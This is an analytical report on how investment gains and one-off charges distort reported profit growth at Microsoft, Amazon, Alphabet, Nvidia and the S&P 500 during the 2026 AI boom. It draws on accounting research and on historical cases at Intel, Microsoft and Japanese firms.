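An investment gain raises reported growth in the quarter when the company records it, then lowers growth a year later because the earlier figure used for comparison is higher. An investment loss does the reverse.

Microsoft's latest quarter contained almost no investment gain, but its reported net income growth of 32% was still misleading because a loss from OpenAI had lowered the 2025 figure. Removing the effect of OpenAI from both years reduces growth to 18%, while removing it only from 2026 leaves growth at 31%. Of the $8.9 billion increase in net income, $3.3 billion came from the change in Microsoft's OpenAI results.

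Amazon's third quarter was distorted in the other direction, because the Anthropic gain had raised the year-earlier figure. Without that gain, a fall of 2% becomes growth of about 47%, although part of this growth comes from unusual charges that lowered the 2025 figure.

Past investment gains will also distort future comparisons. Microsoft's results for October to December 2026 will be compared with a quarter in which OpenAI added $7.6 billion to net income. Alphabet's comparison in the second quarter of 2027 will be harder. If its profit without gains grows 20% by then and it records no new gains, its net income will fall by more than 60%. Headlines about collapsing profits would be as misleading as those about the record profit in 2026.

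Amazon's comparison is harder to predict because many of its gains have not reached net income. The $42.0 billion in other comprehensive income for the second quarter was about $55.7 billion before tax, slightly more than the gains included in net income. Adding the $36.3 billion that had built up by March brings the gains outside net income to about $92 billion at the end of June. If Amazon converted all the notes at that value, the conversion would add roughly $69 billion to net income after tax, more than three times what Amazon earned in the third quarter.

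Investors also compare each quarter with the one before, especially at Nvidia, where sales grow quickly. Between the April and July quarters of 2026, Nvidia's operating income grew 19%, but its net income grew only 2% because its gains on shares fell from $15.9 billion to $7.8 billion, according to NVIDIA (2026). A reader who followed only net income would have concluded that Nvidia's growth had nearly stopped. Net income also grew more slowly than operating income in the next quarter, by 9% compared with 22%.

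By the October quarter, the effect of the gains on Nvidia's earnings was very small. It reported $2.70 a share under GAAP and $2.68 by its own definition, a total difference of about $0.5 billion. Larger effects could easily return, because Nvidia bought $42.4 billion of shares in other companies in the six months to July. Over that time, its holdings of listed shares grew from $12.9 billion to $42.8 billion, and its private holdings from $22.3 billion to $51.2 billion. A 20% fall in the price of the listed shares would reduce Nvidia's pre-tax profit by $8.6 billion, about 13% of its operating income in the July quarter.

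### Unusual charges in operating income

Even without investment gains, earnings can mislead, because fines and other unusual charges lower operating income. A large charge in one year makes the next year's growth look better than it was. This happened at three of the four companies.

| Quarter to | Charge a year earlier | Operating income a year earlier, $ billion | The same without the charge | Reported growth | Growth without the charge |
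|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, September 2026 | $3.5 billion fine | 31.2 | 34.7 | 30% | 17% |
| Amazon, September 2026 | $2.5 billion settlement, $1.8 billion severance | 17.4 | 21.7 | 61% | 29% |
| Nvidia, April 2026 | $4.5 billion on H20 chips | 21.6 | 26.1 | 147% | 105% |

Alphabet's charge was a European Commission fine in the year-earlier quarter. The reported operating margin rose from 30.5% to 31.8% of revenue, but the year-earlier margin without the fine was 33.9%. Excluding the fine, operating income grew more slowly than revenue and the margin fell by about two percentage points, provided that the 2026 quarter contained no similar charge.

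Adding back the fine also lowers Alphabet's net income growth without investment gains, from 25% to about 10%. Companies usually can't deduct fines from their taxable profit, so the whole $3.5 billion is added to the year-earlier figure, raising it from about $26.6 billion to $30.1 billion. The 10% growth is well below the 17% growth in operating income, mainly because Alphabet's other income excluding those gains, which includes interest, fell from $2.0 billion to $0.4 billion.

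Amazon's operating margin still improved under the same test, but by less. In its third-quarter results for 2025, Amazon (2025) disclosed charges for a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer protection agency, and for dismissing staff. Without these charges, its operating margin would have been 12.0% instead of 9.7%. The record margin of 13.9% in 2026 was therefore an underlying improvement of about two percentage points rather than four.

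The settlement was charged entirely to Amazon's North American business, whose operating income appeared to grow by 82%. Without the settlement, it grew by about 19%. Removing the charges also reduces the growth in Amazon's net income excluding investment gains from 47% to between 16% and 20%, depending on how much of the settlement was tax-deductible.

Nvidia's charge concerned the H20, a chip it had designed for China. Nvidia does not exclude this charge from its own adjusted figures, so the charge still inflates the 139% growth in net income without gains. Excluding it as well reduces the growth to about 98%. Nvidia's reported net income more than tripled, but the profit from its business roughly doubled, which is still extremely fast for a company of its size.

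Deciding what counts as unusual requires judgement. A reader measuring demand for a company's products can reasonably remove the fine and the settlement. If the reader treats severance as a recurring cost, as the SEC staff's guidance suggests, and removes only the settlement, Amazon's operating income grew 41%. Alphabet's growth in the last quarter of 2026 will look faster because the same quarter of 2025 included a $2.1 billion charge for employee compensation at Waymo, its self-driving car business. Removing that charge would correct the comparison, but paying employees is part of running a business.

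The timing of sales events can also distort operating income. Amazon held its Prime Day sale in the third quarter in 2025 but mostly in the second quarter in 2026. Amazon estimates that its sales growth in the third quarter would otherwise have been about four percentage points higher. Adding the two quarters together largely removes this distortion. Operating income for the six months rose 52%, or 36% without the settlement and severance.

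Even operating income may include some revaluations. When Amazon forecast its operating income for the third quarter of 2026, it assumed no effect from remeasuring its energy derivative contracts, whose value depends on energy prices. This suggests that such changes can affect operating income.

Companies also change their own definitions. Nvidia used to exclude share-based pay from its non-GAAP costs, but began including it in the quarter to April 2026. Its forecast for the quarter to January 2026 put non-GAAP operating expenses $1.7 billion below the GAAP figure. In its forecast for the October quarter, under the new definition, the difference was only $0.2 billion. Nvidia has recalculated its earlier results to match. Someone who took the year-earlier profit from the original announcement would underestimate growth, because that figure was calculated before deducting share-based pay.

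### When an earnings "beat" is false

Before a company reports its results, analysts forecast its earnings per share, and data firms such as FactSet and Zacks publish the average. Journalists call a result above the average a "beat" and one below it a "miss". These forecasts generally leave out investment gains, because analysts can't know when a private company will raise money or what price investors will pay. Companies' own forecasts don't help either. Nvidia excluded gains and losses on shares from its forecast of other income for the quarter to January 2026, and Amazon forecasts its sales and operating income but not its net income.

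GAAP earnings include investment gains, so comparing them with a forecast that excludes those gains can produce a large earnings surprise unrelated to the company's business.

| Quarter to | Reported earnings per share | Average forecast | Apparent surprise | Earnings without gains | Surprise without gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, September 2025 | $2.87 | $2.26 | +$0.61 | ≈$2.18 | ≈−$0.08 |
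| Alphabet, June 2026 | $9.11 | $2.88 | +$6.23 | $2.85 | −$0.03 |
| Alphabet, September 2026 | $2.12 | $3.01 | −$0.89 | $2.67 | −$0.34 |
| Nvidia, October 2026 | $2.70 | $2.47 | +$0.23 | $2.68 | +$0.21 |

The June 2026 quarter had by far the largest false beat. Ortutay (2026), in *Google's Q2 earnings of $112.11B beat Wall Street's expectations on AI boom*, noted that Alphabet had published no adjusted figure comparable to the forecast, but the headline didn't mention this. Without the investment gains, Alphabet's profit was close to expectations, at three cents a share below the forecast. Its revenue beat the forecast by $2.7 billion.

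Alphabet's shares rose slightly after that announcement but were down 3% later that evening. Investors apparently gave the record profit little weight. Most of them had no reason to be surprised by it, because SpaceX's share price and Anthropic's new valuation were already public.

AP's *Alphabet* (2025), a short article that software generated from Zacks data, reported that Alphabet's earnings of $2.87 a share for the September 2025 quarter beat the forecast of $2.26. About 69 cents of those earnings came from investment gains. Without them, Alphabet would have been slightly below the forecast.

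The European fine complicates this result because it reduced earnings by about 29 cents a share. If analysts had left the fine out of their forecasts, the comparable figure was about $2.47, and Alphabet did beat expectations, but by 21 cents instead of 61. The same problem affects operating income. investingLive's *Alphabet posted better-than-expected Q3 earnings and revenue* (2025) called it "slightly softer", at $31.2 billion against a forecast of $32.1 billion, but the fine was about four times as large as the shortfall. If some analysts included the fine and others didn't, neither comparison is exact.

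Investment losses can exaggerate a miss in the same way. Alphabet's earnings for September 2026 were 89 cents below the forecast given in *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (Huamani, 2026). The loss on shares explains 55 cents of this, but the remaining 34 cents were a real disappointment, not an accounting effect. 凤凰网 also reported that adjusted earnings had missed expectations.

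For Nvidia's October quarter, 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Q3 2027* (2026) used the adjusted figure of $2.68, which is the right one to compare with a forecast of $2.47. Nvidia beat that forecast by about 8%, and almost none of the difference came from investment gains.

Another test that excludes investment gains is to compare a company's operating income with its own forecast. Amazon forecast operating income of $22.5 billion to $26.5 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and earned $28.1 billion, although its net income fell that quarter. The test has a weakness, because Amazon's forecast assumes no new legal settlements or restructurings. A large settlement could push operating income below the forecast even if customers bought as much as Amazon had expected.

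## Investment gains in market-wide profit growth

The S&P 500 is an index of about 500 large US companies. To measure its profit growth, data firms add up the companies' profits in dollars and compare the total with that of a year earlier. A gain at one large company can therefore outweigh the results of dozens of smaller ones. Nvidia's gain of about $7.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026 roughly equalled the combined profits of the 70 companies in the index that earned least, according to Axios' *Big earnings failed to answer the big AI questions* (2026). The effect of a gain on the growth rate is:

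Percentage points added = gain after tax ÷ all companies' profits a year earlier × 100

*Earnings Insight*, FactSet's weekly report, put profit growth for the second quarter of 2026 at 52.0%, the highest since 2021, and at 33.8% without Alphabet and Amazon (Butters, 2026). These rates and the two companies' own profits imply that the whole index earned about $620 billion in the second quarter of 2025 and $940 billion a year later. Alphabet's gain therefore added about 12 percentage points to growth, and Amazon's added between six and seven.

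S&P 500 earnings growth rose from 24.8% to 37.9% in the week when Alphabet reported, and Alphabet accounted for 92% of the increase in dollars, according to Butters (2026), in *Alphabet Drives S&P 500 Earnings Growth to Highest Level Since 2021*. A week later, Amazon's results helped lift growth to 47.4%, according to Butters (2026), in *Amazon Drives S&P 500 Earnings Growth for Q2 Above 45%*. Without Alphabet and Amazon, it was 28.8%. By 24 August, growth was 51% with the two companies and 32.6% without them, according to Estrada (2026), in *The S&P 500’s earnings surge looks incredible. Two companies explain why*. Published figures differ partly because FactSet's "blended" rate combines actual results with forecasts for companies that have not yet reported.

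### Why FactSet kept the gains in

FactSet uses whichever version of earnings most analysts forecast for a company. Alphabet and Amazon publish only GAAP earnings per share, and most analysts forecast them on that basis, so FactSet counted Alphabet's $9.11 a share in full, including its investment gain. Butters noted that some analysts had also calculated Alphabet's earnings without the gain. Most analysts forecast non-GAAP earnings for Nvidia, so FactSet used $2.22 a share, which excludes investment gains, instead of the GAAP figure of $2.46.

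This rule is consistent, but the resulting total includes only some companies' investment gains. Including Nvidia's would have added almost another percentage point to growth. Valetkevitch reported that the data firm LSEG also mixes GAAP and non-GAAP figures.

### Removing the companies or only their gains

FactSet's lower figure leaves out Alphabet and Amazon entirely, including their advertising, retail and cloud businesses. Removing only their investment gains can give a different figure. Suppose an index contains many companies, including Company A, which owns a stake in a start-up.

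| $ billion | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A's profit from its business | 20 | 30 | 50% |
| Company A's investment gain | 0 | 30 | |
| Other companies' profits | 80 | 88 | 10% |
| Total | 100 | 148 | 48% |
| Total without Company A | 80 | 88 | 10% |
| Total without the gain | 100 | 118 | 18% |

The 10% is profit growth at the other companies, and the 18% is profit growth across all the businesses, including Company A's, without the investment gain. If Company A's business had not grown, the total without the gain would have risen only 8%, less than the 10% for the other companies. Anyone studying the AI boom needs the figure that excludes only the gain, because excluding Alphabet and Amazon entirely also removes two of the largest sellers of AI computing.

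For the second quarter of 2026, excluding Alphabet and Amazon from the index gives nearly the same profit growth as removing only their investment gains. The other companies' profits grew by 33.8%. Without the gains, Alphabet and Amazon's combined profits grew by about 27%, which brings growth for the whole index to about 33%.

Market-wide profit growth in the first quarter fell from 29.4% to 22.3% when LSEG removed only the $53 billion of investment gains at Alphabet and Amazon, according to *Magnificent-7 Earnings Preview (26Q2)* (Dhillon, 2026). Goldman Sachs had published lower figures in May, with growth of about 25%, or 16% without the gains, according to *Big Tech Distorts S&P 500 Earnings Picture* (Liyanage, 2026).

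Goldman calculated its figures before all companies had reported, which probably explains most of the difference in the headline rates. It also deducted nine points, compared with LSEG's seven. Goldman strategist Ben Snider said the 16% excluded "one-time benefits", which may include an $8 billion tax benefit at Meta. That would account for about one point.

Goldman also found that the median company, the one in the middle when all are ranked by growth, increased its earnings by 11%. The median gives large companies no more weight than small ones, so it is a better measure of how widely growth has spread.

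### The third quarter of 2026

Growth then fell sharply, to 28.9% with 90.8% of companies reported, according to *S&P 500 Q3 Earnings On Track For +28.9% Growth* (Prior, 2026). The final figure is probably slightly higher, because Nvidia had not yet reported and later beat its forecast.

Most of the fall in profit growth from 52.0% to 28.9% came from investment results. Alphabet and Amazon together recorded gains of about $15 billion after tax in the third quarter of 2025. A year later, Alphabet recorded a loss of $6.7 billion and Amazon did not specify a gain. If the index earned between $620 billion and $680 billion in the earlier quarter, removing these items raises growth from 28.9% to about 33%.

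| Quarter of 2026 | Reported growth | Adjusted growth | What the adjustment removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (Goldman Sachs) | ≈25% | ≈16% | One-time benefits |
| First (LSEG) | 29.4% | 22.3% | Gains at Alphabet and Amazon |
| Second (FactSet) | 52.0% | 33.8% | Alphabet and Amazon entirely |
| Second (estimate) | 52.0% | ≈33% | Gains at Alphabet and Amazon |
| Third (estimate) | 28.9% | ≈33% | Gains and losses at Alphabet and Amazon |

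Reported profit growth fell by almost half between the second and third quarters, while growth excluding investment gains hardly changed. However, the third quarter had an easier comparison because Boeing, Meta and the telecommunications company EchoStar had all taken large charges a year earlier, as MarketWatch's *These surprising stocks could be some of the biggest drivers* (2026) pointed out.

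Companies' earnings also beat analysts' estimates by only 2.7%, the smallest margin since late 2022, according to MarketWatch's *Corporate America's profit numbers are just barely beating Wall Street's expectations* (2026). The margin had been 26.5% in the second quarter, or 10.8% without Alphabet and Amazon, so only part of the decline came from the disappearance of investment gains.

### How strong growth was without the gains

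Alphabet's and Amazon's investment gains exaggerated a profit boom that would have existed without them. Even excluding the two companies, the second quarter was the seventh in a row in which profits grew by at least 10%. Profits rose in ten of the index's eleven sectors, and 86% of companies beat their earnings forecasts, according to Butters. The companies' combined net profit was 17.0% of revenue, or 15.1% without Alphabet and Amazon, and either figure would be the highest since FactSet's records began in 2009. Revenue, which does not include these gains, grew 15.5%, the most since 2021.

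Only part of that boom came from AI. Energy companies' profits rose 146%, helped by an oil price 45% higher than a year earlier. Unusual items also remained in the figures after FactSet excluded Alphabet and Amazon. EchoStar reported a non-cash gain of $9.7 billion from removing a business from its consolidated accounts, and large charges at the drug companies Gilead and Merck reduced the total.

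Profit growth was also concentrated in a few companies. In October, FactSet estimated third-quarter growth at 29%, or 20% without Nvidia and the memory-chip maker Micron (Nordqvist, 2026, *Why strong headline earnings growth needs a closer look*). The Wall Street Journal analyzed forecasts and attributed two-thirds of the quarter's increase to ten companies, and it expected profits at the other companies to grow 10% (정, 2026, *美 S&P500 기업 3분기 순이익 전년보다 30% 증가 전망*).

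The chipmakers' profits show that companies are spending heavily on data centres, but not whether AI users will pay enough to cover the cost.

### A check from the national accounts

The US national accounts include a measure of profit that excludes investment gains by definition. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates US gross domestic product, estimates what corporations earn from current production. A rise in the price of SpaceX shares produces no goods or services, so the Bureau does not count it. The Bureau also removes profits that arise only because inventory has become more expensive, which matters when oil prices jump, and replaces the depreciation companies report with its own estimate.

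The figures cover both private and listed companies, so they include the losses of AI developers outside the S&P 500. Suppose a private developer pays a cloud company $10 billion for computing to answer its users' requests, and the users pay the developer $4 billion. Supplying the computing costs the cloud company $7 billion.

| $ billion | Revenue | Costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company, in the S&P 500 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
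| AI developer, outside the index | 4 | 10 | −6 |
| Both, as in the national accounts | | | −3 |

The S&P 500's profits rise by $3 billion, while profits in the national accounts fall by $3 billion. The national accounts figure is what users paid minus the cost of serving them, which is close to this report's definition of a real boom. If profits in the national accounts grew much more slowly than S&P 500 profits even after an analyst removed investment gains, losses at private AI developers could be one reason.

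Investment gains would not be the only reason national profit figures differ from the profits listed companies report. The national figures include many small companies that have nothing to do with AI, and they leave out most of what US companies' suppliers earn abroad. They also treat much spending on research and software as investment, so the cost of training an AI model reduces profit only gradually. As in company accounts, Nvidia's profit on chips sold to a cloud company counts at once, while the buyer's cost is spread over years.

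Data revisions can also delay this check. In the current figures, national profits peaked in 1997, while the S&P 500's earnings kept rising until 2000, shortly before a recession. Investors had less warning at the time because the Bureau initially estimated higher profits and only later revised them down.

### What strategists made of the gains

In August 2026, the Financial Times calculated that Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft had combined "other income" of more than $160 billion in the latest quarter, up from about $69 billion the quarter before. 凤凰网's *AI巨头突然多赚1万亿，钱却不全是业务挣的* (2026) describes the report in detail. After tax and excluding interest, the investment gains at Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia were about $123 billion.

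Snider told the newspaper that the gains raised the question of whether growth came from real demand or was to some extent misleading. Kasper Elmgreen of Nordea Asset Management thought first-half results clearly overstated companies' repeatable earnings. Louise Dudley, a portfolio manager at Federated Hermes, said adjustments of this size added risk, but the companies deserved some credit for backing successful businesses. The analysts in the report also considered US technology companies' core profits strong.

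Manish Kabra of the bank Société Générale said that doubts about the quality of earnings had led investors to cut the companies' price-earnings ratios from about 25 to 20. The S&P 500's ratio of price to forecast earnings also fell, by 13.5% between January and 21 October, because forecasts of profits for the coming year rose 31% while the index rose only 13.3%, according to EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Profit Forecasts Climb 31% as Valuation Multiple Falls* (2026).

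Investment gains probably did not cause this fall directly, because analysts generally leave future gains out of their forecasts. Kabra's explanation fits the lower ratio, but other worries, such as the cost of building data centres and the war in Iran, could also explain it.

### The comparison in 2027

Scott Chronert of Citigroup warned in the same report that the gains could cause profits to fall in 2027. The risk is greatest in the second quarter. The index reported profits of $940 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but about $825 billion without the gains at Alphabet and Amazon. If there are no new gains, all other profits must grow about 14% by the second quarter of 2027 to match the reported total.

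| Growth in profits without gains | Reported growth, second quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|
| 5% | −8% |
| 10% | −4% |
| 14% | 0% |
| 20% | +5% |

The effect is much smaller for the whole year. The two companies' gains in the first three quarters of 2026, minus Alphabet's loss, came to roughly $150 billion after tax, a little under 5% of what the index is likely to earn in the year. If there are no further gains, reported profit growth in 2027 will be about five percentage points lower than growth excluding the gains. Reported profits could then fall only if growth excluding the gains slowed to less than about 5%. In August analysts expected total profits to grow 14.4% in 2027, after 31.2% in 2026.

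New gains could also postpone the problem. The Financial Times expected large valuation gains to continue in 2027 if Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares. If Amazon converted its remaining Anthropic notes in the second quarter of 2027, the gain could offset much of the difficult comparison with a year earlier, but it would create another difficult comparison in 2028.

In November Chronert and a colleague, Patrick Galvin, still considered the outlook for earnings solid, according to MarketWatch's *Profit surprises are normalizing* (2026). But they emphasised the risk from the cost of financing AI. They thought interest costs could exceed what analysts had assumed, because the large cloud companies were using up their cash and borrowing more.

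## Which parts of profit last

Analysts remove investment gains from profit because they expect the rest to predict future profit better. Researchers have tested this by measuring persistence, the extent to which one year's profit continues into the next. Their results support removing the gains, but also show that some parts of operating income fade quickly and that companies often exclude costs that later recur.

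### How researchers measure persistence

The standard test is a regression, a statistical method that estimates how one quantity varies with others across many observations. It splits this year's earnings into two parts and uses both to predict next year's:

Next year's earnings = a + b × core earnings + c × non-core earnings + error

Researchers usually divide the amounts by the company's total assets to compare large and small companies. The coefficient b is the share of an extra dollar of core earnings that remains a year later, on average, and c is the same share for non-core earnings. A coefficient of 1 means the extra dollar lasts in full, 0 means it disappears, and a negative number means it partly reverses. The constant a is the same for every company, and the error is whatever the formula does not predict.

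Suppose b is 0.8, c is 0.1 and a is $2 for every $100 of assets. A company with $100 of assets, $10 of core earnings and no investment gain should earn $10 next year. A company with the same assets, $5 of core earnings and a $5 investment gain should earn only $6.50, although both reported $10 this year. A forecast based on total earnings would be the same for both companies, because it gives b and c the same value.

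A gain with a low c still has value. A company whose stake rises by $1 billion is $1 billion richer before tax, even if the stake never rises again. But an investor who mistakes the gain for annual income and applies a price-earnings ratio of 20 pays $20 for each $1 of gain.

### Operating income also has parts that fade

The best-known study of this kind, Sloan's *Do Stock Prices Fully Reflect Information in Accruals and Cash Flows* (1996), divides profit differently. It compares the part of earnings that companies had received in cash with accruals, the part that rests on accounting entries. Accruals include sales that customers have not yet paid for and growth in inventory, minus depreciation. The sample covered 40,679 company-years from 1962 to 1991 and excluded banks and insurers.

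An extra dollar of earnings was followed by 84 cents of extra earnings the next year, or 85.5 cents if the dollar came from cash and 76.5 cents if it came from accruals. The gap is modest, but it appeared in 86% of industries and widened when Sloan used companies' rankings instead of the amounts, which limits the influence of extreme cases. Companies with unusually high or low accruals returned to average profitability within about three years, while those with unusually high or low cash flows were still far from average after five.

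The 10% of companies with the highest accruals looked the most profitable, with earnings of 15% of assets, but on average they generated almost no cash. Most of the differences in accruals came from customers' unpaid bills and inventory. If a chipmaker or cloud company's sales growth consists mainly of money customers still owe, its earnings would therefore be less reliable than its operating income suggests.

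Sloan's study defined earnings as operating income, which excludes investment gains. It therefore did not test whether those gains last, though it is sometimes cited as evidence that they don't. Its cash flow figure also leaves out capital expenditure, so a company can score well on it while spending far more on data centres than it takes in.

### Core earnings and investment gains

Rouen, So and Wang, in *Core Earnings*, came closer to testing the premise. They used more than 60,000 company-years from 1998 to 2017, for which the research firm New Constructs had gone through annual reports and classified each item. To calculate core earnings, they started from net income and removed eight kinds of item:

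- acquisition costs
- currency effects
- discontinued businesses
- legal and regulatory events
- pension items
- restructuring
- gains and losses that the company itself labelled "other"
- other gains and losses that New Constructs judged temporary or outside the main business

The removed items averaged 19% of average net income, and roughly half appeared only in footnotes and other parts of the report outside the income statement. Core earnings persisted more than net income, while the removed items persisted relatively little. Core earnings also helped predict net income up to five years ahead. An outside firm classified the items, so managers had less opportunity to choose exclusions that made their results look better.

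The sample ends in 2017, just before unrealised gains on shares began to enter US net income. Insurers provide the best evidence on what happened next, since they own a lot of listed shares. *Net Income Measurement, Investor Inattention, and Firm Decisions* (Amornsiripanitch, Huang and colleagues, 2022) regresses each insurer's earnings per share on the previous quarter's, before and after the change. Persistence fell significantly once earnings included the gains, and was higher when the gains were excluded.

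*Essay on Capital Market Reactions to a New Accounting Standard Update* (Yang, 2022) also found that persistence fell, more so among insurers that held many shares than among those that held few.

The two studies disagree about whether investors were misled. Amornsiripanitch and colleagues found that share prices began to react to the gains when insurers announced their results, although anyone could have estimated the gains earlier by following the stock market during the quarter. A gain equal to 1% of an insurer's share price came with an extra return of about 0.7 percentage points over three days. Yang found that investors did not treat the affected insurers as riskier and that analysts' forecasts were no less accurate.

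Both can be right, because investors reacted less to gains at insurers that many analysts followed. Far more analysts follow Alphabet and Amazon than follow most insurers, which may be why Alphabet's record profit in July 2026 did so little to raise its share price.

Insurers' gains are hard to predict because the prices of listed shares already reflect most of what investors know. Gains on private stakes can be easier to predict because they reach the accounts late. For example, a reader could expect a gain when Amazon converts its remaining Anthropic notes. Such gains would look persistent in a regression, but only because of the delay in recording them.

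Losses under the equity method come from the investee's own business, so a loss this year makes one next year more likely. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's losses, for example, was outside Microsoft's core business but was not a random fluctuation.

### Excluded costs that come back

The same research gives reasons to distrust companies' own adjustments to profit. Many companies, including Nvidia until 2026, exclude share-based pay, although Rouen and colleagues point out that this expense recurs and comes from the main business.

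*A Decade Later*, a study of trends in non-GAAP reporting, found that managers had begun to exclude recurring items more often, and in much larger amounts. The excluded items had also become more persistent, which one would not expect if companies were removing only unusual events. Analysts' exclusions showed the same pattern, so an analyst's adjusted figure is not necessarily a check on the company's.

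Investors may also be slow to price in the items that companies exclude from pro forma earnings. *Implications of Components of Income Excluded from Pro Forma Earnings* (Landsman, Miller and Yeh, 2007) examined whether these items help forecast profitability and whether share prices value them accordingly. Its results generally agreed with earlier research by Doyle and colleagues, which concluded that the market misprices them.

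To guard against selective adjustment, anyone who excludes a type of gain from profit must exclude the same type of loss, in every period. Suppose a company's business earns slightly more each year while the value of its investments rises and then falls.

| $ billion after tax | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from the business | 20 | 22 | 24 | 66 |
| Investment gain or loss | +30 | −25 | 0 | +5 |
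| Net income | 50 | −3 | 24 | 71 |
| Excluding losses only | 50 | 22 | 24 | 96 |
| Excluding gains and losses | 20 | 22 | 24 | 66 |

Excluding only the loss produces $96 billion of adjusted profit, $25 billion more than the company earned from all sources. Each adjustment might look reasonable by itself, since the loss in Year 2 was unusual. Readers can see the bias only by adding up the years. Microsoft's adjustment for OpenAI avoids this bias, because the company excluded the losses in 2025 and has excluded the gains since.

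The rule works well for investments, which can gain or lose value. But severance, fines and inventory write-downs are almost always costs, so excluding them overstates profit, even when done consistently. It is better to spread these costs over several years. If a company pays $1.8 billion in severance every third year, its core earnings should include about $0.6 billion of that cost each year.

### Intel and Microsoft after the dot-com boom

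Around 2000, Intel and Microsoft made large gains on shares in other technology and telecommunications companies. Under the accounting rules of the time, they generally recorded a gain when they sold or exchanged the shares and a loss when they wrote them down. The figures below come from the companies' annual reports. Microsoft's financial years end in June.

| $ billion | Operating income | Gain or loss on investments, before tax | Net income |
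|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 1999 | 9.8 | +0.9 | 7.3 |
| Intel, 2000 | 10.4 | +3.8 | 10.5 |
| Intel, 2001 | 2.3 | −0.5 | 1.3 |
| Microsoft, 2000 | 11.0 | +1.7 | 9.4 |
| Microsoft, 2001 | 11.7 | −2.2 | 7.3 |
| Microsoft, 2002 | 11.9 | −2.4 | 7.8 |

Microsoft's results fit the premise well. Its net income fell 22% in 2001, mainly because it wrote down investments in cable and telephone companies. But customers kept buying its software, and operating income rose in both 2000 and 2001. A reader who ignored the investment gains in 2000 and the investment losses afterwards would have had an accurate picture of the business.

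Intel's investment gains disappeared, and its operating income fell 78% as well. In 2000, operating income had grown only 6% while net income grew 44%, so removing the gains would have shown that the business was growing more slowly than it seemed, but not that operating income was about to fall. Revenue fell 21%, and Intel could not cut its costs nearly as fast. Higher charges for past acquisitions caused part of the fall in operating income, but without them it would still have fallen by about 60%.

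The difference probably comes from what the two companies sold. Intel sold chips for computers and networks, and customers can postpone buying equipment when money is scarce. Some of those customers had been spending money from investors who were also bidding up technology shares, and others had borrowed from their suppliers. Microsoft sold software mostly to established businesses and computer makers, who kept paying.

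Nvidia's position in AI is closer to Intel's in this respect, while Microsoft's office software is closer to its own position in 2000. Renting computing to AI developers is somewhere in between, because the contracts can last for years but some customers depend on investors for funding.

### Japanese companies' financial profits in the 1980s

In the late 1980s, many Japanese manufacturers and trading companies made money by speculating in shares, bonds and property, a practice known as *zaitech*, or financial engineering. These profits helped to hide a squeeze on what exporters earned from selling goods, caused by the yen roughly doubling against the dollar between early 1985 and the end of 1987.

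Rising share prices also made it cheap to raise money to invest. Companies sold bonds that came with warrants, which gave the holder the right to buy the company's shares at a fixed price. Investors wanted the warrants enough to accept very low interest. The company could put the money into other companies' shares or into bank deposits that paid more than the bonds cost. Many Japanese companies owned shares in one another, so a general rise in the market increased the value of their holdings in each other.

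An early warning came in September 1987, when Tateho Chemical Industries, a small magnesia producer, announced that it had lost about 28 billion yen on bond futures. The speculation ended, but the company still makes magnesia.

The Nikkei share index then fell from almost 39,000 at the end of 1989 to below 15,000 in August 1992. The financial profits turned into losses. The warrants became worthless, so companies had to repay the bonds without the cash they had expected from investors using the warrants to buy new shares. Operating businesses also suffered as the economy slowed. Japanese companies' ordinary profit, which combines operating and financial results, fell by almost half between the 1989 and 1993 financial years, according to the Ministry of Finance's corporate statistics. That total does not show how much of the decline came from each source.

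Japanese companies' financial profits had very little to do with what they sold. A carmaker's profit on bank shares, for example, was no evidence that people wanted more cars. Investment gains on AI developers are harder to dismiss, because the developers sell AI, and a rise in their value may reflect demand for it.

### Whether investment gains are evidence of demand

The argument for counting investment gains is that they can result from real growth in AI sales. Suppose an AI developer's sales triple, and investors respond by paying three times as much for its shares. A cloud company that owns a tenth of the developer then records a large gain because customers bought more AI. An analyst who removes this gain from the cloud company's profit and then ignores it loses evidence about whether the boom is real.

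The price may even contain information that isn't yet visible elsewhere. Investors in a large funding round can often see a developer's contracts and unpublished accounts, and they lose money if they misjudge them. Ou and Penman's *Accounting Measurement, Price-Earnings Ratio* describes earnings as reflecting the information in share prices only after a delay. On this view, a rise in the value of Anthropic or OpenAI could be an early sign of sales that will later show up in the cloud companies' operating income.

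The main problem with this argument is that a share price combines what a company has sold with what investors hope it will sell. One way to separate them is to write the value of the company as its yearly sales multiplied by the price investors pay per dollar of sales:

Value of the company = yearly sales × price per dollar of sales

| | Yearly sales, $ billion | Price per dollar of sales | Value, $ billion | Gain on a 10% stake, $ billion |
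|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | $20 | 200 | |
| Sales triple | 30 | $20 | 600 | 40 |
| Sales rise by half and optimism doubles the price | 15 | $40 | 600 | 40 |

The investor records the same $40 billion gain in both cases, although sales are twice as high in the first. A reader has to look up the developer's sales to tell which case applies, and those sales are themselves evidence of demand. The gain then adds only investors' opinion about the future. Counting both the sales and the whole gain would count the same customers twice.

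Even in the first case, investors who pay $20 for each dollar of sales must expect sales to keep growing and the developer eventually to make a good profit on them. The debate is about whether customers will pay enough to cover the cost of AI. If investors assume they will, the resulting share price isn't independent evidence that they will.

A rise in the values of AI developers is weak evidence that a boom is real, because optimism raises prices in both real and false booms. Suppose these values would rise in 90% of real booms and 80% of false ones. Someone who began with a 50% belief that the boom was real should increase it to only about 53% after seeing a rise. A fall would be more informative, reducing the belief to 33%, because it would happen in 10% of real booms and 20% of false ones. These percentages are invented, but the result holds whenever rising prices are common in both kinds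 of boom.

Share prices can fall because interest rates rise or because investors were too optimistic earlier, even while use of the technology grows. Internet use, for example, kept growing after the dot-com crash. Large investment gains can also come just before a fall in operating income. Intel's gains were largest in 2000, the year before its operating income fell by more than three-quarters, so anyone who read them as an early sign of demand for its chips would have been wrong.

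An investment gain is most informative when the investors who set the price do no business with the developer and have seen its accounts, and when the developer's sales later exceed what those investors expected. That last condition can be checked only afterwards, from what customers paid.

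## How depreciation of AI hardware shapes operating income

Operating income excludes investment gains, but it can still make a company that is building data centres quickly look better than it is, because the company deducts the cost of servers gradually, through depreciation. It spreads that cost over the servers' useful life, which is the number of years its managers estimate it will use them.

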